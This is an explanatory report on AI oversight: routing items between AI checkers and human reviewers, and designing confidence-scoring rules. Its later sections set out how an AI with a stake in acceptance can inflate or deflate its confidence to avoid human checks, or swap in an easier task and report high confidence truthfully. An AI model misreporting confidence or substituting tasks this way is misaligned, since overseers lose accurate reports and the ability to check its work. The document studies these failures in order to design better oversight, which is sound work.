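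The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The researchers tested routers that used only the AI's confidence and others that also used the human's. The best router reached 69.3%, or four more correct verdicts out of 952 than the AI alone. A difference that small could easily be luck, and the researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

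The routers left at least 93% of the items to the AI, which makes sense because the AI was more accurate than unaided people even on the items where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues examined these items separately, taking the bottom tenth of most sources. Low confidence correctly identified items that were hard for the AI, which was right on only 37.7% of the 122 in the test set, but people were right on only 28.4%.

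The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence items. In "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on items it had got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so the assistance mainly helped them agree with the AI when it was right. Using assisted people's verdicts instead of the AI's on all 122 items would add less than one correct verdict.

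The other method, "subtask delegation", had GPT-5-mini break each item into smaller questions, about nine on average. It answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest (about a fifth) to people, and combined all the answers into a verdict. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a search, but fell by 41.7 points on the graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because each source had so few low-confidence items.

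Subtask delegation made no difference on the deception items because GPT-5-mini didn't ask anyone whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the AI might be misleading somebody about gardening, for example, GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about gardening. An overseer who lets an AI divide up the work also lets it decide which questions reach a human, and it can leave out the most important one.

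### The most that routing could gain

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest set of items so far in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 3,957 items from eight datasets, all relevant to overseeing AI systems. Some required judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, or whether a model was lying or secretly sabotaging a task. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning, bias and human values. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific and took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini provided the AI verdicts.

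Their paper also gives a way to calculate how much there is to gain. The "opportunity", Ω, is the share of items that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong. The "risk", R, is the share that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. For Sonnet and unaided people, the items divided as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

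Let B be the share that both get right. The AI's accuracy is then B + R, and the human's is B + Ω. A perfect router, which picks a correct verdict whenever there is one, achieves B + R + Ω. This is Ω more than the AI alone and R more than the human alone. The gain over whichever of the two is better is therefore the smaller of these amounts:

gain = min(Ω, R).

Here Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and people on 62.5%, and a perfect router would reach 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone. The formula also shows why a very good partner doesn't guarantee a large gain. If one party is right about nearly everything the other gets right, either Ω or R is close to zero and there is no reason to route.

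This ceiling is much higher than any real router could reach. In the running example, if the human's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, a perfect router would be right on 98.6% of items. Even an overseer who knew the AI's exact reliability on every item would reach only 95.4%. Opportunity also includes lucky guesses. On true-or-false questions, flipping a coin would give the right answer on half of the items the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right 65.3% of the time, that is an opportunity of 17.4%, more than the people in this study had. A large gain requires a large opportunity, but a large opportunity is weak evidence that people know something the AI doesn't.

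Shi and colleagues tested how much of the 12.7 points they could capture. They measured the AI's confidence by asking the AI for it, by checking agreement across five answers, and by using two entropy-based measures. They tried three rules: choose whichever party is more confident, send the item to the human when the AI's confidence is below a threshold, or use both confidence levels to predict which party is more likely to be right. They fitted these rules on one set of items and tested them on another.

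The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, corrections and human–AI pairings. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the human and the AI, even though the researchers counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items in each combination. This comparison is demanding because an overseer without trusted labels would not know which party was better on each dataset. But routing also fell far short of the perfect router. The researchers also tried probes and trained confidence estimators on a smaller Qwen model, where they helped on some datasets but not others.

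Stated confidence predicted whether the AI was right with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three people predicted whether they were right less well, with an AUROC of 0.64. Correcting the AI's confidence levels improved calibration across the whole collection, but within each dataset they were still off by 14 to 18 points on average, so a correction that works for a mix of tasks may not suit any of the individual tasks.

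### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tried the two kinds of assistance from Xu and colleagues' study with changes meant to reduce over-reliance. Sonnet now offered three candidate answers in random order, without showing its confidence. Gemini handled the subtasks and explained why each one mattered to the overall question.

Neither the candidate answers nor the subtasks changed people's overall accuracy much. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But both kinds of help made people much less accurate on items that the AI got wrong. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers on the items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks on the items Gemini got wrong. On items that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the subtasks.

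This trade-off hurts routing, because the overseer can already get correct verdicts from the AI and needs people for the items the AI gets wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, human accuracy rose by 2 points, but the share of items that people got right and the AI got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%. The highest accuracy a perfect router could reach therefore fell by about 5 points.

In one dataset, unaided people correctly identified 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents. With the candidate answers they identified 81.2%, and with the subtasks 84.9%. They were better at recognising safe plans, but an overseer checking for dangerous behaviour may care much more about the unsafe ones.

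The changes meant to encourage independent judgement seem to have had little effect. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other two candidates was right, people choosing from the list rarely picked the right one. On the lie-detection items, they did so only 11% of the time, although they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work rather than contributing their own.

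Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of people could account for some of the drop. The assistants also had no web search, while the AI verdicts used for comparison on the factual questions were made with it. This probably contributed to human accuracy falling 26.3 points on one factual dataset when people saw the candidate answers. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier studies, in that people benefit from an AI's suggestions mostly when the suggestions are right. That benefit is of little use to an overseer who already has the suggestions.

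### Measuring when people beat the AI

An overseer could also measure how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence and build the routing rule from that. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this with statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers corrected these probabilities to make them well calibrated.

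In the first stage, 1,501 people from Prolific each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true, x, and a link to a Google search. The researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing x. The AI is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so it should decide alone when the larger of these exceeds V(x). This is the threshold rule from the running example, except that the human charges no fee and a measured accuracy that varies with the AI's confidence replaces the fixed 85%.

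When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than the AI. The rule was therefore to give people the statements in between and let the AI decide the rest. The researchers also used the function V(x) to predict how well untried arrangements would work, and tested five of these in a second stage with new participants.

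| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI on everything | – | 73.3% |
| People on everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People on everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People on everything | Its exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Nothing about the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Its exact probability | 74.9% |

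Routing with the exact probability was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, a gain similar to that from unaided people in Jain and colleagues' study. Agarwal and colleagues' evidence is stronger in one respect, because they fixed the rule before collecting the data used to test it. The predictions for all five arrangements were also within 1.6 points of the results.

Once routing was in place, showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing (0.2 points, which could be chance). This is expected because people only received statements the AI was unsure about, and "55% likely to be true" is not much help. A quotation from a relevant web page can help even when the AI's overall conclusion is uncertain.

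When people made every decision, they would have done better to copy the AI. They gave it too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own opinions. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to human accuracy, while correcting any distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. This looks like under-reliance, possibly because a bare number is easier to dismiss than a verdict with an argument attached, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

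Agarwal and colleagues also estimated a more realistic ceiling than the perfect router, using a statistical model that combined the AI's probability and the person's in the best way. That ceiling was 75.3% accuracy. Routing reached 74.9%, so on this task the simple rule was almost as accurate as the best combination of the two.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers projected results for a newer AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements. The rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but the gain over the AI alone would shrink to 0.4 points, because people would be only slightly better than the AI on most of those statements. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These projections assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever AI it comes from.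 Some of Sol's apparent mistakes may not be real ones, since 12 of the 20 that the researchers examined had wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Why fact-checking gained and other tasks mostly did not

The table shows accuracy in the four studies, both overall and on the items where the AI was unsure. For Agarwal and colleagues, those items are statements the AI gave a 50% probability. Shi and colleagues' figures are for Sonnet, except the change from routing, which is averaged over all configurations.

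| Study | AI, all items | People, all items | AI, unsure items | People, unsure items | Change from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% | +1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 28.4% | +0.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | – | – | −0.3 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 73.3% | 68.9% | 50% | 62% | +1.6 |

The quality of the confidence signal explains part of the difference. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was right 92% of the time above the threshold and 60.5% below it. Knowing only which side of the threshold each sentence was on would give an overseer an AUROC of about 0.68, and the full range of confidence levels should do better. Sonnet had a similar AUROC of 0.73 in Shi and colleagues' study, but some of that may come from Sonnet being less sure about one whole dataset than another, which doesn't help with routing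 if people find the same dataset difficult.

On Xu and colleagues' deception items, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. People could have helped with these items because they noticed social manipulation and signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. In one of the three deception sets, people were slightly more accurate than the AI. Shi and colleagues also found a relatively large opportunity for people to correct the AI in deception tasks, but routing by confidence and routing by item content missed many of the same corrections. Confidence-based routing may therefore be weakest on the items where an overseer looking for AI misbehaviour most needs people.

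Human accuracy on the routed items probably matters more than the AI's uncertainty signal. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the uncertain sentences than on all sentences, while the human majority's was only 9 points lower. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy fell by 31 points, so its uncertainty identified hard items about as well, but people were still less accurate than the AI on those items. An ordinary person can check a sentence against the web, but many of Xu and colleagues' questions needed specialist knowledge. People correctly answered only 12.5% of the items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. All four studies recruited from Prolific, so specialists might have done much better.

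The number of possible answers may also matter. On a true-or-false question, an AI that is completely unsure is right half the time, so a person needs only a little knowledge to do better. On a question with many possible answers, a person who doesn't know the subject will almost always be wrong. Before relying on a threshold, an overseer could have people check a sample of low-confidence items with known answers. If the people are no more accurate than the AI, sending them more of these items will add expense without improving accuracy.

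Routing also helps only when people and the AI make different mistakes. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence items, even a perfect router would have been right only 53.3% of the time, because the AI and the human majority were both wrong on the rest. Overlap was less of a problem in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Within the true statements and within the false ones, the correlation between the AI's probabilities and those of unaided people was between 0.13 and 0.20. GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training while people could search Google, and different sources of information tend to produce different mistakes. Some of this advantage disappears when the AI can search too.

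People may still complement an AI better than another AI does, even though the results from routing were disappointing. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly mistakes coincided on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both always fail together. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 for a model and people. On the test items, a perfect router would reach 74.9% with the two models, and between 78.1% and 79.1% with one model and people. However, it is hard to identify the items where people would correct the AI without already knowing the answers.

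## Rewarding honest confidence reports, and why it fails when the report decides who checks

The researchers in these routing experiments used whatever confidence the AI reported. A developer can also train an AI checker to report its confidence accurately by rewarding reports that match the results. Formulas for such rewards have existed for decades, and under them the AI does best by reporting honestly, as long as it gains nothing else from its reports. In checking work, however, a high confidence report also means that no human checks the AI's verdict. If the AI gains even a little from avoiding that check, it can often do better by misreporting its confidence.

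### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if no report gives a higher expected reward than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of paying an expert $5 whatever they report, which is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

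The Brier score is strictly proper. Let r be the AI's stated confidence. The AI pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if its verdict is right and r² if it is wrong. With reliability p, it expects to pay

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the best report.

On a hard item in the running example, where p is 0.60, an honest AI expects a penalty of 0.24. If it stated 98%, it would expect 0.384. Some reasonable-looking formulas don't make honesty the AI's best strategy. If the reward were the stated confidence r when the verdict was right and 1 − r when it was wrong, an AI with p = 0.60 would do best by stating 100%, because raising r would increase the reward 60% of the time and reduce it by the same amount 40% of the time.

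The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly, though. Overstating confidence by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected penalty and overstating it by 20 adds 0.04, while being certain and wrong gives a penalty of 1.

### When acceptance also pays

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) add a reward for acceptance to the Brier score. They weight the report's accuracy by w_C and acceptance without a human check by w_A.

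Suppose that the chance of acceptance equals the stated confidence, so the overseer accepts a verdict with 70% confidence 70% of the time. Leaving out the term that doesn't depend on r, the AI's expected payoff is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A r.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2w_C(r − p) + w_A = 0, so the best report is

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

If w_A is a fifth of w_C, the AI adds 10 points to every report, capped at 100%. It would report 70% on the hard items and 100% on the easy ones.

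An overseer who knew the weights could allow for the exaggeration. The bigger problem is accepting verdicts in proportion to confidence. In the running example, even if the AI were honest, the overseer would accept 60% of the hard verdicts and send some easy ones to the human, at a cost of 8,288. The exaggeration raises the cost only to 8,400. With honest reports, accepting only the verdicts above a confidence threshold would cost 5,600.

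But a threshold makes exaggeration much more attractive. Suppose the overseer accepts verdicts at 80% confidence or above, and the AI has a verdict with p = 0.70. If it reports 70%, the human checks the item. If it reports 80%, it gains w_A and its expected penalty rises by only w_C × (0.80 − 0.70)² = w_C × 0.01. Any stake in acceptance above a hundredth of w_C therefore makes overclaiming the better choice. For a threshold t, the AI overclaims when

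w_A > w_C(t − p)².

The hard items have p = 0.60, so a stake just over 0.04 w_C is enough to make the AI claim 80% confidence on all 200 of them. The overseer would then accept everything and incur a loss of 9,600.

Another strictly proper rule would change the expected penalty for exaggerating but not remove the problem. With the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, claiming 80% instead of 70% adds 0.028 w_C to the expected penalty. Under any such rule, the added penalty for exaggerating just enough to reach the threshold approaches zero for verdicts just below it.

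### Raising the threshold

If the overseer knows how large the AI's stake is, it can raise the threshold to offset the AI's inflated reports. Lovén and colleagues show that the right threshold is the required reliability plus √(w_A/w_C). The table applies this formula to the running example's requirement of 0.80, assuming that every accepted verdict is worth the same to the AI.

| Stake in acceptance, w_A/w_C | With a threshold of 0.80, the AI overclaims when p is above | Threshold that restores correct routing |
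|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | None |

With a stake of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.90, for example, the AI will claim 90% on a verdict with p = 0.80, but not on one with p = 0.79. The AI overstates its confidence by claiming 90% on everything between 0.80 and 0.90, but the overseer still accepts exactly the verdicts it would have accepted if it could see p.

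A sharp threshold is still the overseer's best rule when the stake is small. If the chance of acceptance rises in a straight line with confidence, the overseer always accepts some verdicts it should check, or checks some it should accept. Lovén and colleagues prove that no straight-line rule can do as well as the raised threshold. An overseer that chooses the best available rule therefore gives the AI a reason to overclaim.

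When the stake exceeds (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, no threshold works perfectly, because the AI will claim certainty on some verdicts below 0.80. The running example has no items between 0.60 and 0.98, so requiring 100% confidence there would keep out the hard items until the stake passed 0.16. With larger stakes, accepting some confidence levels only part of the time can do better than a threshold, but Lovén and colleagues leave the best rule for the general case as an open problem.

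The overseer also needs to know the AI's stake in having its verdicts accepted, and may have to estimate it from only the AI's past reports and results. If the stake varies between verdicts, a single threshold may not suit them all.

### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Lovén and colleagues consider an AI that chooses an action, states its chance of success and acts if the overseer approves. Ideally, the AI would be calibrated, helpful (always choosing the most valuable action) and fully autonomous (never having to leave a decision to a human). Their main theorem is that an AI cannot fully achieve all three if, on some tasks, the most valuable action is less reliable than the overseer requires.

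To prove this, consider a task where the most valuable action has a 60% chance of success and the overseer requires 80% for approval. An AI that is helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports 60%. The overseer then refuses, so the AI doesn't have full autonomy.

The AI can still have any two of these properties under a sharp threshold. If it gives up autonomy, it reports 60% and the overseer sends the task to a human. If it gives up calibration, it claims 80% and goes ahead. If it gives up helpfulness, it replaces the task with an easier one, provided it can do that one reliably enough to meet the threshold. For example, an AI asked to check whether a change to a program breaks anything might check only that the program still starts, then truthfully report high confidence. This may be the hardest of the three for an overseer to notice, because the AI's confidence would match its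 results.

The model assumes that the AI knows its exact chance of success, that the overseer cannot see it, and that the overseer announces the approval rule in advance. It also uses an unusually strict definition of calibration, under which the stated probability must match the true chance of success on each item. Under the usual definition, an AI could have all three properties by stating its average reliability, 90.4%, on every item, but that would not help route items.

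The theorem is not very surprising. If some verdicts need a human check, an honest AI will have some of its verdicts checked, which is also what the overseer wants. The more important result is that an AI with a stake in having its verdicts accepted may do better by reporting miscalibrated confidence than by letting humans check its verdicts.

### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. They gave it 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. They had the model produce up to 32 answers per task instead of training it, and a program selected the answer with the highest payoff. The payoff was the Brier score plus a reward for confidence above a threshold. They tried six limits on the number of answers, six reward sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds, for a total of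 540 configurations.

Without a reward for acceptance, choosing from 32 answers instead of taking the model's only answer halved the Brier penalty. With the largest reward, the penalty was 41% higher than with no reward. The selected answers also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's own accuracy was below a threshold of 0.70, 65.8% of the selected answers had confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 18.6% when the model gave only one answer and 19.2% when the program chose among several at random. All five of the researchers' predictions held for this model and for two other small open-weight models.

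These results don't show that an AI would learn to overclaim. The program that selected the answers had information on which ones were correct and directly maximised the theory's payoff, so it was almost bound to favour answers above the threshold. One of the five predictions, that overclaiming would occur mainly on tasks below the threshold, also held under random selection, because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks. The smallest non-zero stake tested was 0.25 w_C, so the experiment doesn't show whether much smaller stakes would have the same effect.

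The researchers calculated the confidence levels from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. They had first tried asking the model for its confidence, but it reported 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, which left too little variation to study.

### Do trained models have a stake in acceptance?

The theory can apply even if the AI neither wants acceptance nor knowingly misstates p, because training makes rewarded outputs more common. If reports just above the threshold earned the most reward, a model could learn to produce them without anything like a plan to deceive. Whether the theory applies therefore depends on whether acceptance affected the rewards during training.

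The AI would have a reason to overstate its confidence if the developer trained it inside the approval system and rewarded it only for completed work, because it would get no reward for a verdict that the overseer sent to a human. Lovén and colleagues' formula describes this case. Training might also encourage overstatement indirectly, if human raters preferred answers that sounded confident. Lovén and colleagues treat this as a separate problem in the most common ways of training on human preferences, because those methods include no accuracy score to penalize overstated confidence. Better training data or a better model of what people want could help with this problem.

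Suppose a developer scores the AI's reports only for accuracy and a customer later installs an approval threshold. If the AI doesn't learn from the customer's decisions, acceptance never affects its rewards, and the theory gives no reason to expect overclaiming. This could change if the developer trained the next version on records of which verdicts the customer accepted.

Even when acceptance affects the rewards, training might not lead the AI to overclaim. With a threshold of 80%, an AI that honestly reports 70% would get a slightly lower reward for reporting 71%, and would gain only by reaching 80%. Training that makes small adjustments may therefore stay at the honest report unless the AI's reports vary enough to reach the threshold sometimes. Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes reports above the honest level when they vary around their average in a bell-shaped pattern. They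 also construct cases where the reports vary less symmetrically and the push disappears or reverses. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version, which would limit overclaiming if the earlier version was well calibrated.

Overconfidence alone is poor evidence that a model has a stake in the checking decision. Barkan and colleagues' models were overconfident even when warned that overconfidence would be costly. A cluster of reports just above the threshold would be much better evidence if it moved when the overseer changed the threshold. Lovén and colleagues produced such a cluster by selecting answers, and they leave to future work whether training does the same.

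### When nobody learns whether accepted verdicts were right

So far, we have assumed that the AI receives an accuracy score on every item. In ordinary checking work, though, the overseer may learn whether a verdict was right only when a human examines the item. The scoring can then give the AI a stake in acceptance even if w_A is zero.

On a hard item, an AI that honestly reports 60% gets a human check and an expected penalty of 0.24. If it claims 80%, the overseer accepts the verdict, nobody scores it and the penalty is zero. If the developer instead rewards the AI with 1 minus the penalty for each scored item, the AI gets nothing for accepted verdicts and does better when a human checks. On an easy item, it would expect a reward of 0.944 for claiming 79% and nothing for honestly reporting 98%. Adding 1 to every score would make no difference if the overseer scored everything, but when only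 checked items are scored, it replaces the incentive to overclaim with an incentive to underclaim.

Economists met this problem when studying how to pay experts for forecasts that guide decisions. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. After hearing from an expert, the company will choose the option with the better forecast and pay the expert for improving that option's forecast.

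The expert agrees with the company's forecast for wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If they report both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If they report honestly on solar but claim that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore expects to earn more by lying, and the lie leads the company to make the wrong investment.

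Othman and Sandholm identified the underlying difficulty in 2010. As Chen and colleagues explain, the pair showed that a company cannot give an expert a strict reason to be honest about every option if it always uses the forecasts to pick one with certainty. The expert has no reason to be accurate about an option the company will never try.

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by giving every option some chance of selection, whatever the expert reports, and dividing the score by the selected option's chance. They compare this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were unlikely to be chosen, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

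An overseer could apply the same idea by checking a random 5% of accepted verdicts and multiplying the penalties on them by 20. The AI's expected penalty is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the ordinary Brier penalty, so it no longer gains by avoiding the score. This costs less than in the energy example, where the company must sometimes make an investment it thinks is worse, because the overseer only has to pay for some extra checks. Checking 5% of the 800 easy items would cost 200 in fees. If the checks are very rare, however, the penalties have to be very large, which can make training erratic. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses the same logic to score advice against an outcome that the overseer observes whether or not it follows the advice.

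The human's mistakes also affect what the AI learns to report. If the human is right 85% of the time on true-or-false items and makes mistakes independently of the AI, the two agree with probability 0.15 + 0.70p, where p is the AI's probability of being right. An AI scored against the human's verdicts would do best by stating 84% on easy items and 57% on hard ones. The overseer could convert these figures back into the AI's reliability, but only if it knew the human's accuracy and the two made mistakes independently.

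Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their scores. If the AI also gains w_A from acceptance, the extra checks and larger penalties don't remove that gain, so the earlier condition for overclaiming still applies.

### Asking for a recommendation instead

The overseer may not need a probability for every item. It could instead ask the AI to recommend either accepting the AI's verdict or calling the human, follow that recommendation, and reward the AI according to the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which rewards lead an expert to make the best recommendation and honestly predict how well it will turn out.

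Using only the Brier score for that prediction would be a mistake, because it rewards predictable results whether they are good or bad. Suppose the AI has answered a difficult specialist question and thinks its answer has a 5% chance of being right. If it recommends its own answer and honestly reports that chance, it expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it recommends a human who is right 85% of the time, it expects a penalty of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so it does better by recommending its own answer, which it thinks is 95% likely to be wrong.

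Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the rewards that work are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose a share pays 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 0.05 whenever the overseer uses the human. (The human's fee of 5 is 0.05 of the cost of an error.) The overseer sells shares at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily. The AI buys until the price reaches the amount it expects a share to pay, which reveals its estimate. If it expects a share to pay v and buys m shares, its expected profit is

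mv − m²/2,

which is highest when m = v. The maximum profit is v²/2, so the AI also has a reason to recommend whichever choice has the higher expected value.

To make this comparable with the Brier score, the overseer can sell twice as many shares at each price. The AI's maximum profit is then v², and it loses as much from a mistaken estimate as it would under the Brier score. It can expect 0.98² = 0.96 from accepting an easy verdict, 0.60² = 0.36 from accepting a hard one and 0.80² = 0.64 from calling the human. It therefore recommends the human only for the hard items, which gives the overseer the full saving of 4,000.

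A stake in acceptance does less damage under this arrangement. For a verdict with p = 0.70, wrongly recommending acceptance reduces the AI's profit from 0.64 to 0.49, so the stake would have to exceed 0.15 w_C to make this worthwhile, compared with 0.01 w_C when the AI only had to exaggerate its confidence. A stake of 0.01 w_C would still lead the AI to recommend acceptance for verdicts with p between about 0.794 and 0.80, but those mistakes harm the overseer very little. The recommendation works better because the AI shares the loss from a bad routing decision, while the Brier score penalizes it only for reporting an inaccurate number.

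The disadvantage is that the overseer gets less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the overseer can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about the recommendation and its expected value, not about other details of what might happen. When the AI refers an item to a human, it doesn't reveal how doubtful its own verdict was, so an overseer short of human hours cannot rank the referred items. The overseer could instead raise the fee in the share's value until the AI refers only as many items as people can handle. The overseer must also find out whether final verdicts were right, though a random sample is enough if the payments are suitably larger.

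### Cancelling or removing the stake

Another approach is to compensate the AI for losing acceptance. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who care how their forecasts are used, such as employees whose predictions affect their company's strategy. His rules compensate an expert when an honest forecast leads to a decision they dislike. For an AI checker, this would mean giving it w_A whenever its report sends an item to the human. It would then receive w_A whether or not the item went to the human, and the Brier score would again make honesty the best choice. Rewards for abstaining use a similar idea.

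The payment has to roughly match the AI's stake. If it exceeded the stake by 0.04 w_C, the AI would gain by reporting just under 80% on the easy items too, because understating its confidence there would lose it only (0.98 − 0.80)² w_C = 0.0324 w_C. The human would then check all 1,000 items, at a total cost of 20,000. In training, the developer controls the rewards and may find it simpler not to reward acceptance at all.

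Competition between experts offers a different solution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers two or more experts with zero-sum scores, so one expert's gain is another's loss. The decision maker can then get honest forecasts for the option it chooses without choosing at random. This depends on the experts having opposed interests. Two AI checkers that both gained from acceptance would share an interest in overclaiming.

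Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is commitment, in which the overseer decides in advance which kinds of task the AI may handle alone and sends the rest to a trusted person or a more capable system. The AI must also refer any permitted task on which its reliability is below the threshold. This assumes that the overseer can block any departure from the agreed policy and that whoever receives the referred tasks will handle them well.

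These assumptions are hard to meet in checking work. An overseer can enforce a rule that people check all medical claims, because it can see which claims are medical, but it cannot directly enforce a rule that the AI refers every verdict below 80% confidence, because only the AI may know which verdicts those are. People also may not do better on the referred items, as Xu and colleagues found.

The other remedy is to have one AI give the verdicts and another, which Lovén and colleagues call the critic, report how likely each verdict is to be right. The developer rewards the critic only for accurate reports, so w_A is zero for the system whose report decides whether a human checks the item. A developer could try something similar with a single model by scoring its confidence reports separately from its verdicts. This would be less secure, because a habit of overclaiming learned in one role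 might carry over to the other.

The critic needs to know as much about the AI's reliability as the AI does. Xiao and colleagues' results with an unrelated model are fairly encouraging on this point. But if the AI has searched the web or run tests, the critic also needs to see what the AI found.

A critic can also look very accurate and still cause many routing mistakes. Lovén and colleagues show that the Brier penalty grows with σ², where σ is the typical error in the critic's estimates, while the share of misrouted items grows with σ. An error of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the penalty, but it can put a verdict with p = 0.77 above an 80% threshold. An overseer with many verdicts near the threshold should judge a critic by its routing mistakes as well as its average score.

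The developer must also not let acceptance influence which critic it chooses. If it trains several critics and keeps the one that sends the fewest items to humans, it is rewarding overclaiming again. Lovén and colleagues' experiment produced overclaiming this way, through selection alone, without any training.

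## Letting the AI decide when to call a human

An overseer can let the AI choose, for each item, whether to give a verdict, which the overseer accepts, or pass the item to a human. The AI then doesn't have to report its confidence. In the running example, the AI's choice is all the information the overseer needs.

### A reward for passing

Suppose the AI earns 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for passing, and loses x points for a wrong verdict. With reliability p, it expects p − (1 − p)x from answering. The overseer wants answering and passing to be equally good when p equals the threshold t, so t = (1 − t)x, and the penalty must be x = t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is then

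p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. For t = 0.80, the penalty is 4. On an easy item, the AI expects 0.98 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90 from answering, so it answers. On a hard item, it expects 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1, so it passes. The human checks only the 200 hard items, and the overseer saves the full 4,000.

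Like Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares, this reward copes better than the Brier score with an AI that has a stake in acceptance. If the AI gains an extra a points whenever it answers, it answers when p exceeds t − a(1 − t). With t = 0.80, the AI keeps the hard items only if a exceeds 1, the whole reward for a correct verdict. If we rescale the reward so that its best and worst outcomes are 1 apart, as under the Brier score, the stake needed is 0.20, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score.

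Lovén and colleagues call this "ask-permission mode". It has the same disadvantages as asking the AI for recommendations. The overseer cannot rank the passed items by how doubtful they are, and somebody has to check at least a sample of the AI's unaided verdicts.

### Giving the AI the overseer's own payoff

The penalty of 4 comes from the overseer's losses, which are 100 for a wrong verdict and 20 for a human check (including the human's expected mistakes). Adding the same amount to every reward, or dividing every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice has the highest expected reward.

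| Outcome | Overseer's payoff | After adding 20 | After dividing by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
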